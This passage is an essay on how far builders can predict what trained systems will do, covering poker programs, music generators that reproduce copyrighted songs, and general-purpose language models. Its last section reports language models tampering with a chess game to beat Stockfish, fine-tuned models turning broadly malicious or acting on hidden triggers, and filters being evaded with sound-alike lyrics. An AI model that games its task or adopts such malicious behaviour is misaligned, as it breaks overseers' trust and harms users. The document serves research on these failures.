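Zinkevich and colleagues had already warned that a strategy with low exploitability inside a simplified game might be easy to exploit outside it. The builders of these programs therefore knew where to expect a weakness, but not how large it was until somebody measured it.

### Libratus

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was a response to this kind of weakness. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how it first computed a strategy for a simplified game by playing against itself. It used this strategy mainly in the first two of the four betting rounds. From the third round on, it calculated a new strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any hands together. If the opponent made a bet Libratus had not prepared for, it calculated a reply to that exact bet instead of rounding it to a familiar one.

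They proved that recalculating in this way leaves a strategy at most 2*d* more exploitable than the best available for those later rounds, where *d* is the program's largest error in estimating what the opponent's hands are worth there. They also tested the method on a variant small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The program's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it rounded unfamiliar bets, and 119 when it calculated a reply to them. They had no such figure for the full game, so the evidence there comes from matches.

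In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. It beat each of them, and its overall margin was 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the hands are treated as independent, a program that was only breaking even would have a probability of about 0.0002 of doing this well. Libratus was trained without human games or expert knowledge of poker.

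Brown and Sandholm knew more about some features of Libratus's play than others. They had chosen most of the bet sizes it could use by looking at what earlier programs commonly bet, and an algorithm had picked a few of the rest. But Libratus also changed the sizes it used from one hand to the next, which forced the professionals to keep adapting. Each night during the match, it picked out bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any it had prepared for, calculated replies to them, and added the replies to its strategy by morning. Before the match began, nobody could have written down the strategy it would use on the last day, because part of that strategy depended on how the four professionals bet.

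Brown and Sandholm also describe an adjustment that would have made Libratus easier to predict, which is to drop actions that its strategy rarely uses. This tends to help a program against other programs that do not adapt, but the added predictability makes it more exploitable. They left the adjustment out of the last two betting rounds in the version that played the professionals, so part of the uncertainty about its bets was deliberate.

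### Six players and no guarantee

Two years later the same researchers built Pluribus, which plays the six-player game most people mean by poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports the results of two kinds of test, shown here with the result for Libratus.

| Match | Hands | Average win per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Probability of so good a result from a break-even program |
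|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | 147 | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional at a time | 10,000 | 32 | 0.014 |

Pluribus played its first match against 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Together, the two matches are good evidence that Pluribus was the better player, though weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Pluribus's win rate of 48 in the first match had a standard error of 25, and Ferguson's loss of 25 in the second, with a standard error of 20, could easily have been bad luck.

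The builders needed these matches more than Libratus's builders did, because they could no longer predict the outcome from theory. The proof above applies only to games between two players with opposite interests. With six players, regret minimisation may not reach an equilibrium, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can still lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player independently chooses a different even spacing and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced.

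A designer could know a poker player's whole strategy, and that all the players were in equilibrium, without knowing that player's average result. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied Kuhn's game with a third player and a fourth card. In the family of equilibria they found, the first player always plays the same way, but his average loss varies from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand, depending on how often the second player bets with weak cards. The second player loses 1/48 on average either way, and anything the first player loses beyond that goes to the third.

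A player can lose more if the players use strategies from different equilibria. In one example from Szafron and colleagues, the second player's loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32, and the three strategies together are no longer an equilibrium. They found this family of equilibria by examining the strategies that regret minimisation produced from different random starting points. This suggests that choices like the one Kuhn's *a* represents remain open in actual training runs, and that chance can decide them.

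Pluribus's builders also learned about its behaviour by watching it train and play. Early in its self-play it sometimes limped, which means it entered a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. Professionals consider this a mistake for everyone but the player who has already put in half that amount, and Pluribus gradually stopped doing it. But it made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by opening a betting round after ending the previous one with a call, which is an error according to poker folklore. Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's donk betting as evidence against the folklore. That seems reasonable, but Pluribus has no equilibrium guarantee, so the habit could also be a weakness that nobody had yet learned to exploit.

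Both habits followed from the rules and the training method, and the builders had not written either into the program. A prediction of Pluribus's play based on professional opinion would have been right about limping and wrong about donk bets. Bluffing was much easier to foresee, because Kuhn had shown long before that good players have to bluff. In a Carnegie Mellon University video, Pluribus wins a hand with what the caption calls "a massive bluff". Only the particular hand and the size of the bet could have been new to its builders.

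### Poker in 2025 and 2026

After Pluribus, Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker", because six-player poker had been the final milestone. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, video games that also involve hidden information, beat top human players, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods, unlike regret minimisation in two-player poker, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

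Specialised poker programs have continued to improve, and much of the recent work uses them to test language models, general-purpose models that learn mainly by predicting text. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) introduced a public service where researchers can test their own programs or language models at two-player no-limit hold'em against a commercial program, GTO Wizard AI. Its builders call it superhuman and report that it beats Slumbot. That result is evidence that the program is strong, but does not show that it is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling found that the 2016 version of Slumbot lost more than three big blinds per hand to a suitable opponent, and a program can beat Slumbot and still share some of its weaknesses.

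Claims about language models vary widely. *SpinGPT* (2025) presents a language-model approach to playing poker "correctly", and *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models can play at expert level without training or solvers (programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies). If that is right, a system can play poker well even though nobody trained it to, and its builders could not have learned this from its training objective. But a claim of expert-level play concerns results against particular opponents and, unlike low exploitability, does not limit how much a better-suited opponent could win.

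Small tests of poker programs can easily mislead. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports how nine language models did in 100 hands each against Slumbot. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 0.12 big blinds per hand, and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won 2.785. The Libratus result implies that winnings in this game vary from hand to hand with a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds. If the language models' results varied as much, an average over 100 hands would have a standard error of about 1.4 and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 2, so the gap of about 2.7 between these models could easily be due to chance rather than skill.

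The test did not always measure the models' own play. When the researchers' software could not read a model's answer, it checked or called on the model's behalf. This happened in 125 of the 232 decisions of one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so its record is a poor guide to its style. These results do not tell us how well language models play poker, and newer models may play differently.

### What builders could foresee at each level

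Marks's view that a trained system stays within what its programmers wrote is strongest when applied to the range of actions the system can take. Libratus's builders knew before it had played a hand that it could only fold, call, or bet an amount their methods allowed. As with AlphaGo, they knew this from the limits on its outputs, not from its training.

For single bets, poker supports the view that designers know a program's aim but not its moves, and the reason is simpler than Vinge's principle. Someone who plays Kuhn's game perfectly still can't know whether an equally good opponent will bluff with a jack this time, because the choice is random. The program's builder can look up the exact probability of a bluff, but further study won't improve the prediction.

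Behaviour is harder to classify. Builders knew from theory that a good program would bluff, and in Kuhn's game it even fixes the proportion of bluffs among the first player's bets whenever he bets at all. But Pluribus's builders did not know from theory that it would make donk bets, and nobody can use theory to work out whether a perfect first player in Kuhn's game will ever open with a bluff. The view about learned goals is therefore right that the objective leaves behaviour unsettled. However, every value of *a* serves the same aim equally well against perfect play, so a designer can be sure of a program's aim without knowing its style of play.

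The builders of a two-player poker program can sometimes know something about its results in advance, beyond the fact that it will play to win. Cepheus's builders have a limit on its average loss against any opponent, whereas Deep Blue's programmers could only judge its strength relative to Kasparov's. This knowledge depends on low exploitability in the full game, which the competition programs of 2016 lacked. With six players, even a perfect equilibrium would not provide such a limit, and Pluribus's builders had to have the program play to find out how well it would do.

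None of this is good evidence that a poker program has learned to pursue something other than chips. The training method makes that unlikely, because it calculates how many chips each action would have won and adjusts the strategy to match. A program trained this way is less likely than CoinRun's agent to learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward. The closest case to a wrong goal is the exploitable competition programs, which had learned to win chips in a simplified game when their builders wanted them to win in the real one. But the builders had designed the simplification, so they knew that the two games differed and could have guessed which opponents would profit from it.

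## Music generators: what their builders know about the next piece

Builders of a poker program can try to predict how many chips it will win, but a piece of music has no such result. Developers train a music generator to predict existing music, and they judge its pieces by how closely they resemble real music and how well they fit the user's request. Before the generator produces its next piece, its builders know very little about what the notes will be and a good deal about the style. They know less than they could about whether the generator will repeat a song from its training data.

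### How a generator draws a piece

Suno, an American company, runs a popular generator that makes songs from written prompts. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, described how the generator works in a copyright judgment of 31 July. Suno's developers converted millions of recordings into tokens, which are small units of numbers. An audio token typically covers 10 to 50 milliseconds of sound and encodes features such as loudness and tone colour. The generator includes a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. A separate step picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the transformer then repeats the calculation.

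The other part is a diffusion model. Developers add random noise to recordings and train a network to estimate the added noise. To produce sound, the software uses the network to estimate the noise in its input, subtracts some of it, and repeats these steps until little noise is left. A generator that uses only diffusion usually starts from pure noise, and different starting noise gives a different piece.

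The networks themselves leave nothing to chance. With the same inputs and weights, the transformer always gives the same probabilities, and chance enters when the software picks a token. An earlier judgment about song lyrics in ChatGPT, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes the settings that control this choice. The most important is temperature, *T*. If the network gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the software picks it with probability

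*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose there are three possible next notes, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the software uses these figures unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19. At zero the software always picks the most probable note. Builders can also limit the choice to the *k* most probable tokens, which excludes very unlikely ones.

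The random seed is the starting value for the procedure that generates the random numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so a builder who fixes the prompt, the settings and the seed can reproduce a piece exactly, but can't foresee it before it is first generated.

### Counting the possible pieces

In an invented example, a music generator produces a 30-second piece in 1,500 steps of 20 milliseconds each. Each step involves 2 bits of uncertainty on average, as much as a choice between four equally likely tokens. The whole piece then involves 3,000 bits, so there are about 2³⁰⁰⁰ comparably likely pieces, a number with more than 900 digits. Even a builder who could read every probability would have practically no chance of predicting the next piece. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the figures, since a tenth of a bit per step would still allow about 2¹⁵⁰ pieces.

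In practice the seed often limits the number of possible pieces further. If it is a 32-bit number, one prompt can lead to at most 4.3 billion different pieces. The builder could in principle generate them all in advance, but listening to them would take about 4,000 years.

The builder of a music generator may be almost certain of the next piece's style without knowing which piece it will be. If the generator has a 98 per cent chance of producing a waltz when asked for one, a builder who predicts a waltz will be right 98 per cent of the time. Lovelace would have allowed much the same foresight to someone who gave the Analytical Engine the rules of harmony. But nobody wrote the rules of the waltz into the generator, so its builder has to find out the 98 per cent figure by listening to samples.

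Poker programs bluff at random so that opponents can't exploit them. Nobody gains by predicting a song, so the builders of a music generator choose the temperature for variety, and setting it to zero would sacrifice only that variety. Cepheus's builders could prove a limit on its average losses against any opponent, but no comparable theorem limits how far a piece of music may depart from its prompt.

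### How well the music fits the prompt

Builders therefore have to measure how reliably a generator does what users ask. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) sets out one way to score this. If a user asks for a tempo of *b*\* beats per minute and software detects a tempo of *b* in the result, the piece scores

exp(−*λ* · max(0, |*b* − *b*\*| − *τ*))

where *τ* is the error the researchers tolerate and *λ* sets how fast the score falls beyond it. With a tolerance of 4 and a *λ* of 0.1, for example, a piece at 123 beats scores 1 when the user asked for 120, and a piece at 134 scores 0.37. For key, a piece scores 1 if both the keynote and the mode (major or minor) are right and 0 otherwise, so random guessing among the 24 keys would average about 4 per cent.

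These scores can give a false impression of control. The instrument score compares the instruments the user requested with the others on a list of five and ignores everything else, so an unrequested violin may not lower it. The researchers also use the tempo score as a reward in training and as the measure of success afterwards. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at satisfying the tempo detector, which would be a mild form of specification gaming.

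Results vary between systems. *Text2Score* (2026) compares five programs that write sheet music from a text prompt. The programs matched the requested tempo in 45, 91, 92, 99 and 100 per cent of cases, though tempo should be one of the easier requests, since a score states it directly. Listeners rated how well the music of three systems fitted the prompt as a whole, and the averages were 3.48, 2.94 and 1.67 out of 5. A builder can't infer one kind of reliability from another, because the program that matched the tempo in 99 per cent of cases produced a valid file in only half its attempts.

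In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to prediction. Their generator, MixAudio, takes recordings instead of text. A new instrumental part is meant to get its tone colour from one short recording, the prompt, and its harmony from a mix of the piece's existing parts, the context. The researchers replaced one input with a recording from another track, kept the other the same, and generated the part again.

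When MixAudio's builders swapped the prompt, the new part's similarity in tone colour to the old prompt fell from 0.92 to 0.64, and its similarity to the new one rose from 0.63 to 0.89. Unrelated recordings score about 0.66 on this measure. When they swapped the context, the correlation with the old context's harmony fell from 0.21 to 0.02 and the correlation with the new one rose from zero to 0.21, while tone colour hardly changed. The builders can therefore predict quite well which feature of the music will change when a user changes an input, but not the notes. A rival system, ACE-Step, followed the prompt but barely the context. MixAudio's builders ran this comparison themselves, so the ranking should be treated with some caution, though the findings about their own system need less.

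Their results also show that similarity to the prompt can overstate how well a system follows it. On tracks outside MixAudio's training data, ACE-Step's parts resembled their prompts in style slightly more than MixAudio's did (0.534 against 0.516). But ACE-Step's parts also had a similarity of 0.123 to prompts from other tracks, while MixAudio's had none. Some of ACE-Step's apparent adherence to its prompts therefore came from parts that resembled almost any prompt.

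In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office announced a report on whether people can claim copyright in what AI systems generate (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). They can do so only where a human author has determined enough of the expressive elements, so the Office had to consider how much a prompt determines. It concluded that, given the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). One reason, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, was that models do not consistently follow instructions.

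The Copyright Office tested this with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture included things the prompts specified, but the generator also supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and a human hand that didn't belong there. This is good evidence that a prompt leaves most of an output open, and a builder who typed the same prompt could not have named those details in advance either. But the Office did get a picture of a cat, so the test isn't evidence that builders can't predict behaviour. The finding also concerns users, who know less about a generator than the people who trained it.

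### Songs that come back

Some pieces are far more likely than the estimate of one in 2³⁰⁰⁰. Suppose that after a certain prompt, a generator gives the next token of an existing song a probability of 99.9 per cent at each of 1,500 steps. It will reproduce the passage exactly about 22 per cent of the time. If the probability at each step is 99 per cent, the chance of an exact copy falls to about 3 in 10 million. But if the generator returns to the song after each departure, only about 15 of the 1,500 tokens will differ, and most listeners would probably recognise the song.

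The training objective encourages memorisation. A generator that learns by predicting the next token gets the best possible score on a training song by giving every token in it a probability of 100 per cent, which amounts to memorising the song. The objective rewards correct predictions equally, whether they come from memorising a song or from learning its style. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) notes a similar problem in evaluation, where measures of quality may look perfect for a model that simply replicates its training examples.

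GEMA, a German society that licenses music for composers and publishers, brought the Suno case over six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The training data contained all six. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s" into Suno's generator, but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. The court still clearly recognised the originals in the pieces the generator produced.

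Suno argued that the lyrics made the similarity to the originals unavoidable, because syllables and stresses largely determine rhythm and melodic shape. The court accepted that lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but held that the same words can be set to completely different tunes, keys and tempos. It also ruled out chance, because the pieces were too long and complex and matched the originals too closely. Its reasoning is convincing for melody and harmony, which the lyrics don't determine, but somewhat less so for rhythm.

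Suno also argued that its model's weights could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. But a builder cannot work out from such a limit which songs a generator has memorised. One per cent of a million recordings is still 10,000, and the court was concerned with only six.

Suno's own explanation in court suggests that it could have foreseen these outputs. The company said that training data may contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the link between its music and details such as its title or lyrics. A user who then types in those details, especially rare ones, tends to get similar music. Anyone who held this view before release could have predicted that entering famous lyrics would produce music like the original. Suno gave the explanation only after GEMA had sued, and it denied having known of any memorisation in its model. GEMA replied that the company should have known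 from research published in 2021.

Other builders knew of the risk. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites research on image generators which found that duplicates in the training data make copying more common and that very specific captions can trigger it. It also notes that ACE-Step's developers warn users about "unintentional copyright infringement". After the judgment, Suno said that it had trained its models "to create new songs, not reproduce existing ones", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* (2026). That may well have been Suno's aim, but a training objective that rewards accurate prediction does not include it.

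In the earlier case, GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics of nine German songs from ChatGPT by asking simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were. LG München I held the operators, not the users, responsible for the outputs. Neither German judgment is final, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) points out, and being responsible for an output is different from having foreseen it. Courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) contrasts the Suno ruling with a British decision on that question. For foreseeability, this disagreement matters less than the fact that the builders trained their systems on songs that later appeared in recognisable form in the outputs.

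### How often it happens

The German cases do not show how often copying occurs. GEMA entered 338 prompts for the six songs, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and presented the clearest output for each song. The other outputs may have included more copies, as GEMA claimed, or hardly any.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few builders measure copying, and names the open generator YuE as an exception. *YuE* (2025) reports a test that compared 1,200 training examples with 1,200 corresponding outputs, each generated from the original lyrics and a 30-second recording. The top 1 per cent of similarity scores between the two sets were well below those between a song and its cover versions. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but such a comparison could easily miss a few copies. If the researchers compared every output with every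 training example, there were 1.44 million pairs, and the top 1 per cent contained 14,400. A dozen copies would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of those.

To find individual copies, Kim and colleagues searched the training data for close matches to 994 instrumental parts that MixAudio had generated, half from inputs that developers had used in training and half from tracks not used in training. Three of the researchers then listened to the 171 parts flagged by at least one of four search methods and confirmed 32 copies. For 31 of these, the training data contained a second registration of the recording used as the prompt, so the researchers could not tell whether MixAudio had copied the prompt or the training data. Only one part reproduced a recording whose owners did not appear in MixAudio's record of its inputs.

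One in 994 is about 0.1 per cent. But when the researchers generated that part eight more times with different seeds, it matched the same recording every time. When they removed the context, none of eight attempts matched it. With so few trials, the true rate of copying for the original set of inputs could be as low as about 70 per cent, but even that is hundreds of times the overall rate.

The inputs that triggered the copying came from the training data, so a builder trying to find copies would have known where to look. The researchers found no case of copying among the 497 parts from unfamiliar tracks. The true rate could still be up to about 0.6 per cent, or higher if their search methods missed some copies. They left out bass, drums and vocals, and they expect lyrics to lead to more copying.

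### Whether it is enough to know the distribution

A builder might reply that nobody needs to know the next piece, any more than a casino needs to know the next card. On this view, a builder who can describe the distribution from which the generator draws its pieces knows everything useful about the next one.

In one sense a music generator's builders have the whole distribution of its possible outputs, because the weights determine it. With a transformer, they can feed in a training song together with a prompt, read the probability of each token in turn, and multiply these to get the probability that the model would generate that song from that prompt. In the Suno case, LG München I noted that researchers detect memorised content in much this way, since a model reproduces it with unusually high certainty. Running the whole training set through the network once more would take less computation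 than training did. Suno's builders had a list of the songs, so they could have looked for memorised ones in a way that AlphaGo's programmers could not have looked for move 37.

However, the check covers only the prompts that somebody thinks to try, and the result can depend heavily on the prompt, as the MixAudio case shows. It may also miss songs reproduced in another key or arrangement. A model can be likely to produce some recognisable version of a song even though each exact sequence of tokens is very improbable.

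Builders usually describe a distribution with a summary figure, for example that 98 per cent of the pieces fit the requested style. Rare outputs hardly affect such a figure, and small tests seldom find them. In *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (2026), listeners rate each system on 25 ten-second clips. A fault that occurs in one clip in a hundred would have a 78 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million pieces, testers would have to check about 3 million, unless they could estimate the rate from more common outputs, as researchers have tried to do with language models.

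Users can easily generate that many. Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers by February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. If each of them made only ten pieces a month, a fault that occurs once in a million pieces would appear about 20 times a month.

How often a copy appears also depends on what people type, and the weights contain no information about that. The Munich court held that nobody could forecast how often the six songs would appear. But some users' habits were easy to anticipate. The court referred to online videos that teach people to make cover versions with Suno by entering the lyrics of famous songs. A builder who tested only ordinary prompts would have underestimated how often copies appear.

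A general idea of what a generator will produce is usually enough for a user who wants a waltz, but not for a composer whose song it copies. Builders who cannot foresee such copies have to catch them. Suno says it now blocks prompts that contain copyrighted lyrics, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes attacks that get past such filters by replacing the words with others that sound the same. Builders can also compare each finished piece with the training data, but the results depend heavily on the method. Of the 32 copies that Kim and colleagues confirmed, their own method, which looks for the same composition, found 29, while CLAP, a general-purpose method for comparing recordings, found one.

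## General-purpose models and conduct their developers did not expect

A music generator may copy a song its builders never expected, but it can only produce sound. Poker and Go programs are limited to bets and moves. The builders of all these systems correctly predicted the kind of output each would have. They may have understood the systems well enough to know what training would produce, or the systems may have had no means of doing anything else. One way to test these explanations is to give the same task to a system with limited outputs and to one without such limits.

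### Two ways to win at chess

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, can respond to a position only with a move. In January and February 2025, Palisade Research told seven language models to beat it. TIME, which reported the study before its publication, calls the task seemingly impossible because Stockfish plays much better than any of the models. The models could reason in a text box before each move, and they entered their moves by typing computer commands (Fortune, 2025), but such commands can do much more than move pieces.

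Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game in 37 per cent of its trials, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its trials, or about one in six of its attempts. TIME reports that the other five models did not try to cheat unless the researchers gave them hints. According to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated until the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". They then cheated more than two-thirds of the time.

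These rates are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that developers change their models without telling users, so a later test might give different results. o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary trials, but the researchers left those out because the rate later dropped, possibly due to tighter safeguards at OpenAI. They also think they underestimated R1's rate, since its service was overloaded and it had less time to reason. Measuring a model's behaviour in one month was therefore not a safe way to predict its behaviour in the next.

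If Palisade's software had accepted only legal moves, none of the seven models could have tampered with the game, whatever they had learned. A chess engine's scope is predictable for the same reason. Marks comes close to this explanation in an earlier article, *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, when he writes that programmers may be surprised by which solution wins "from a range they built in". The programmers of AlphaGo and the dweebs had defined that range exactly, but o1-preview's range included anything a person can do by typing commands, and nobody could list all the commands that work.

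But a wide range of outputs is not enough to produce surprises. The models o1 and o3-mini did the same task and did not tamper with the game. Drexler's argument about information also applies, since a network trained only on chess moves would probably do nothing coherent if someone connected it to a command line. Designers can check a narrow system's outputs and data without understanding its inner workings, but neither check rules out much for a general-purpose model, because its outputs and data are both broad.

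Marks said he would change his mind if a machine did something outside what its programmers had written it to do, and tampering with a chess game looks like a good candidate. A defender could reply that OpenAI trained o1-preview to solve problems and Palisade told it to win, so it did as it was told. The model's notes from one trial contain much the same argument, that the task was to win but "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". Whether the tampering meets Marks's condition depends on how one describes the task, and Palisade did not specify that the win had to come from good moves.

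Even if tampering meets Marks's condition, it doesn't obviously pass the Lovelace test, which requires that the designers cannot explain the output, because the notes make this output fairly easy to explain. Marks treats the two requirements as one, but a system can go well outside its task in a way that everyone understands afterwards.

### Abilities that come from predicting text

Language models can type commands because predicting text requires many abilities. In *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, Aguirre writes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 "just to generate text accurately", but that the model developed many capabilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended. He argues that calling such models narrow merely because they have one training task is misleading.

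Suppose a passage in the training data gives a French sentence followed by a ten-word English translation. A network that can't translate might give each English word a probability of 1 in 50, while one that can might give it 1 in 2. The second network's probability for the whole translation is then 25¹⁰ times higher, or about 95 trillion times. Training therefore favours the ability to translate, even if nobody had translation in mind.

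Anyone who understood this argument could have foreseen that a network trained on enough text would learn some of the tasks recorded in it. This prediction is a useful guide to scope, but it doesn't identify the specific abilities or how strong each will be in a particular model. It also concerns abilities that improve predictions of the training text, whereas researchers have since found that training can change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data never mention.

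### Insecure code and answers about other subjects

Developers often adapt a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which someone who seemed inexperienced asked for computer code and got code with a security flaw that the answer never mentioned. When the researchers asked the resulting model about other things, its answers sometimes praised Nazis or gave malicious advice. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one such model answered a request for its philosophical thoughts by writing that AIs should rule the world. The researchers named this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

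The model still answered most questions normally. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known rate, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, but it is still far too high for a product that millions of people use.

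In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, describes several control experiments and later variations. The Decoder reports another experiment, in which the model wrote insecure code only after a trigger.

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Code with undisclosed security flaws | Sometimes malicious |
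| Similar requests, answered with secure code | Normal |
| Flawed code that the user requested for a security class | Mostly normal |
| Flawed code only when a trigger appears in the request | Malicious when the trigger appears |
| Recipes with poisonous ingredients only in the fish and seafood dishes | Malicious when the sea comes up |
| Names of birds that went out of use after the 19th century | Sometimes those of a person living in the 19th century |

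The security-class experiment suggests that the model picked up on the harm to an unsuspecting user rather than on the code itself, because the code is still insecure but the person asking wants it that way. With the recipes, the fine-tuned model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A designer who tested this model on ordinary questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

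Emergent misalignment surprised its discoverers, who found it by chance. Evans knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted it. Before publishing, the discoverers asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various experimental results, without revealing that this one was real. The respondents did not expect it. Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is limited evidence about the field as a whole, but it is better evidence than people's later recollections of what they would have guessed. This failure was more serious than the failure to foresee move 37, because the experts misjudged a kind of behaviour, not just one output.

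### Reading the training data

Inspecting the data before training would help avoid such surprises with insecure code, but Evans describes cases in which each example looks harmless. In one, his group fine-tuned a model on roughly 90 facts about a person, such as his taste in music. No single fact identified anyone, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. The model gave Hitler's name when asked for its own and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

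In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. About 60 per cent of the time, the second model expressed a preference for owls too. The preference carried over when both models came from the same original model, but not when, for example, one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model, so the meaning of the numbers probably doesn't explain it. A designer could not have foreseen the result by studying the numbers without also knowing which model had written them.

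Evans's group used artificial setups in both experiments, and he thinks it is unclear how often anything like the Hitler case would arise by accident. The effect of the bird names was unintended and surprised his group, though he adds that the names don't affect every model this way.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

At least two dispositions fit the examples of insecure code: writing harmful code but behaving well otherwise, and being malicious in general. Because the examples contain only code, both dispositions score equally well on them, just as colour and shape did with the yellow line. Evans suggests that the second is more likely to begin with, because a character who is malicious only about Python code would be very odd and would hardly ever appear in the pre-training text. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, a helpful character fits the examples, so there is no reason for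 the model's behaviour to change.

According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), models learn from their training text to act like different types of people. The accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), describes a pattern of activity inside the model, named the "toxic persona", that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the original model, it became misaligned without being trained on insecure code.

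Other groups have since manipulated such patterns. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened single patterns in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing a group of patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the patterns and saw the behaviour change.

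The explanation still has critics. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and looks instead at how similarly the original model processes the fine-tuning data and the test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested and warns that a single overall rate can hide different kinds of bad behaviour. Evans himself says nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behaviours that don't spread.

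*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. This is probably the most encouraging result for designers. But researchers presumably have to fine-tune and test some models first to learn which activity goes with which answers, so it is less clear how much the method would have helped before anyone had observed emergent misalignment.

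### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described holding the person at gunpoint. Only two of the twelve models showed a significant difference in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed a significant difference in only one run.

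Evans also found much weaker effects in smaller models. He suggests that learning to write undisclosed flaws may affect a model's wider behaviour only if the model understands why they harm the user. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk at the research institute FAR.AI, he reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. If this trend continues, designers who test a small model to predict a larger one's behaviour may miss the problem entirely. But other kinds of bad examples do misalign smaller models, so small size alone doesn't make a model safe.

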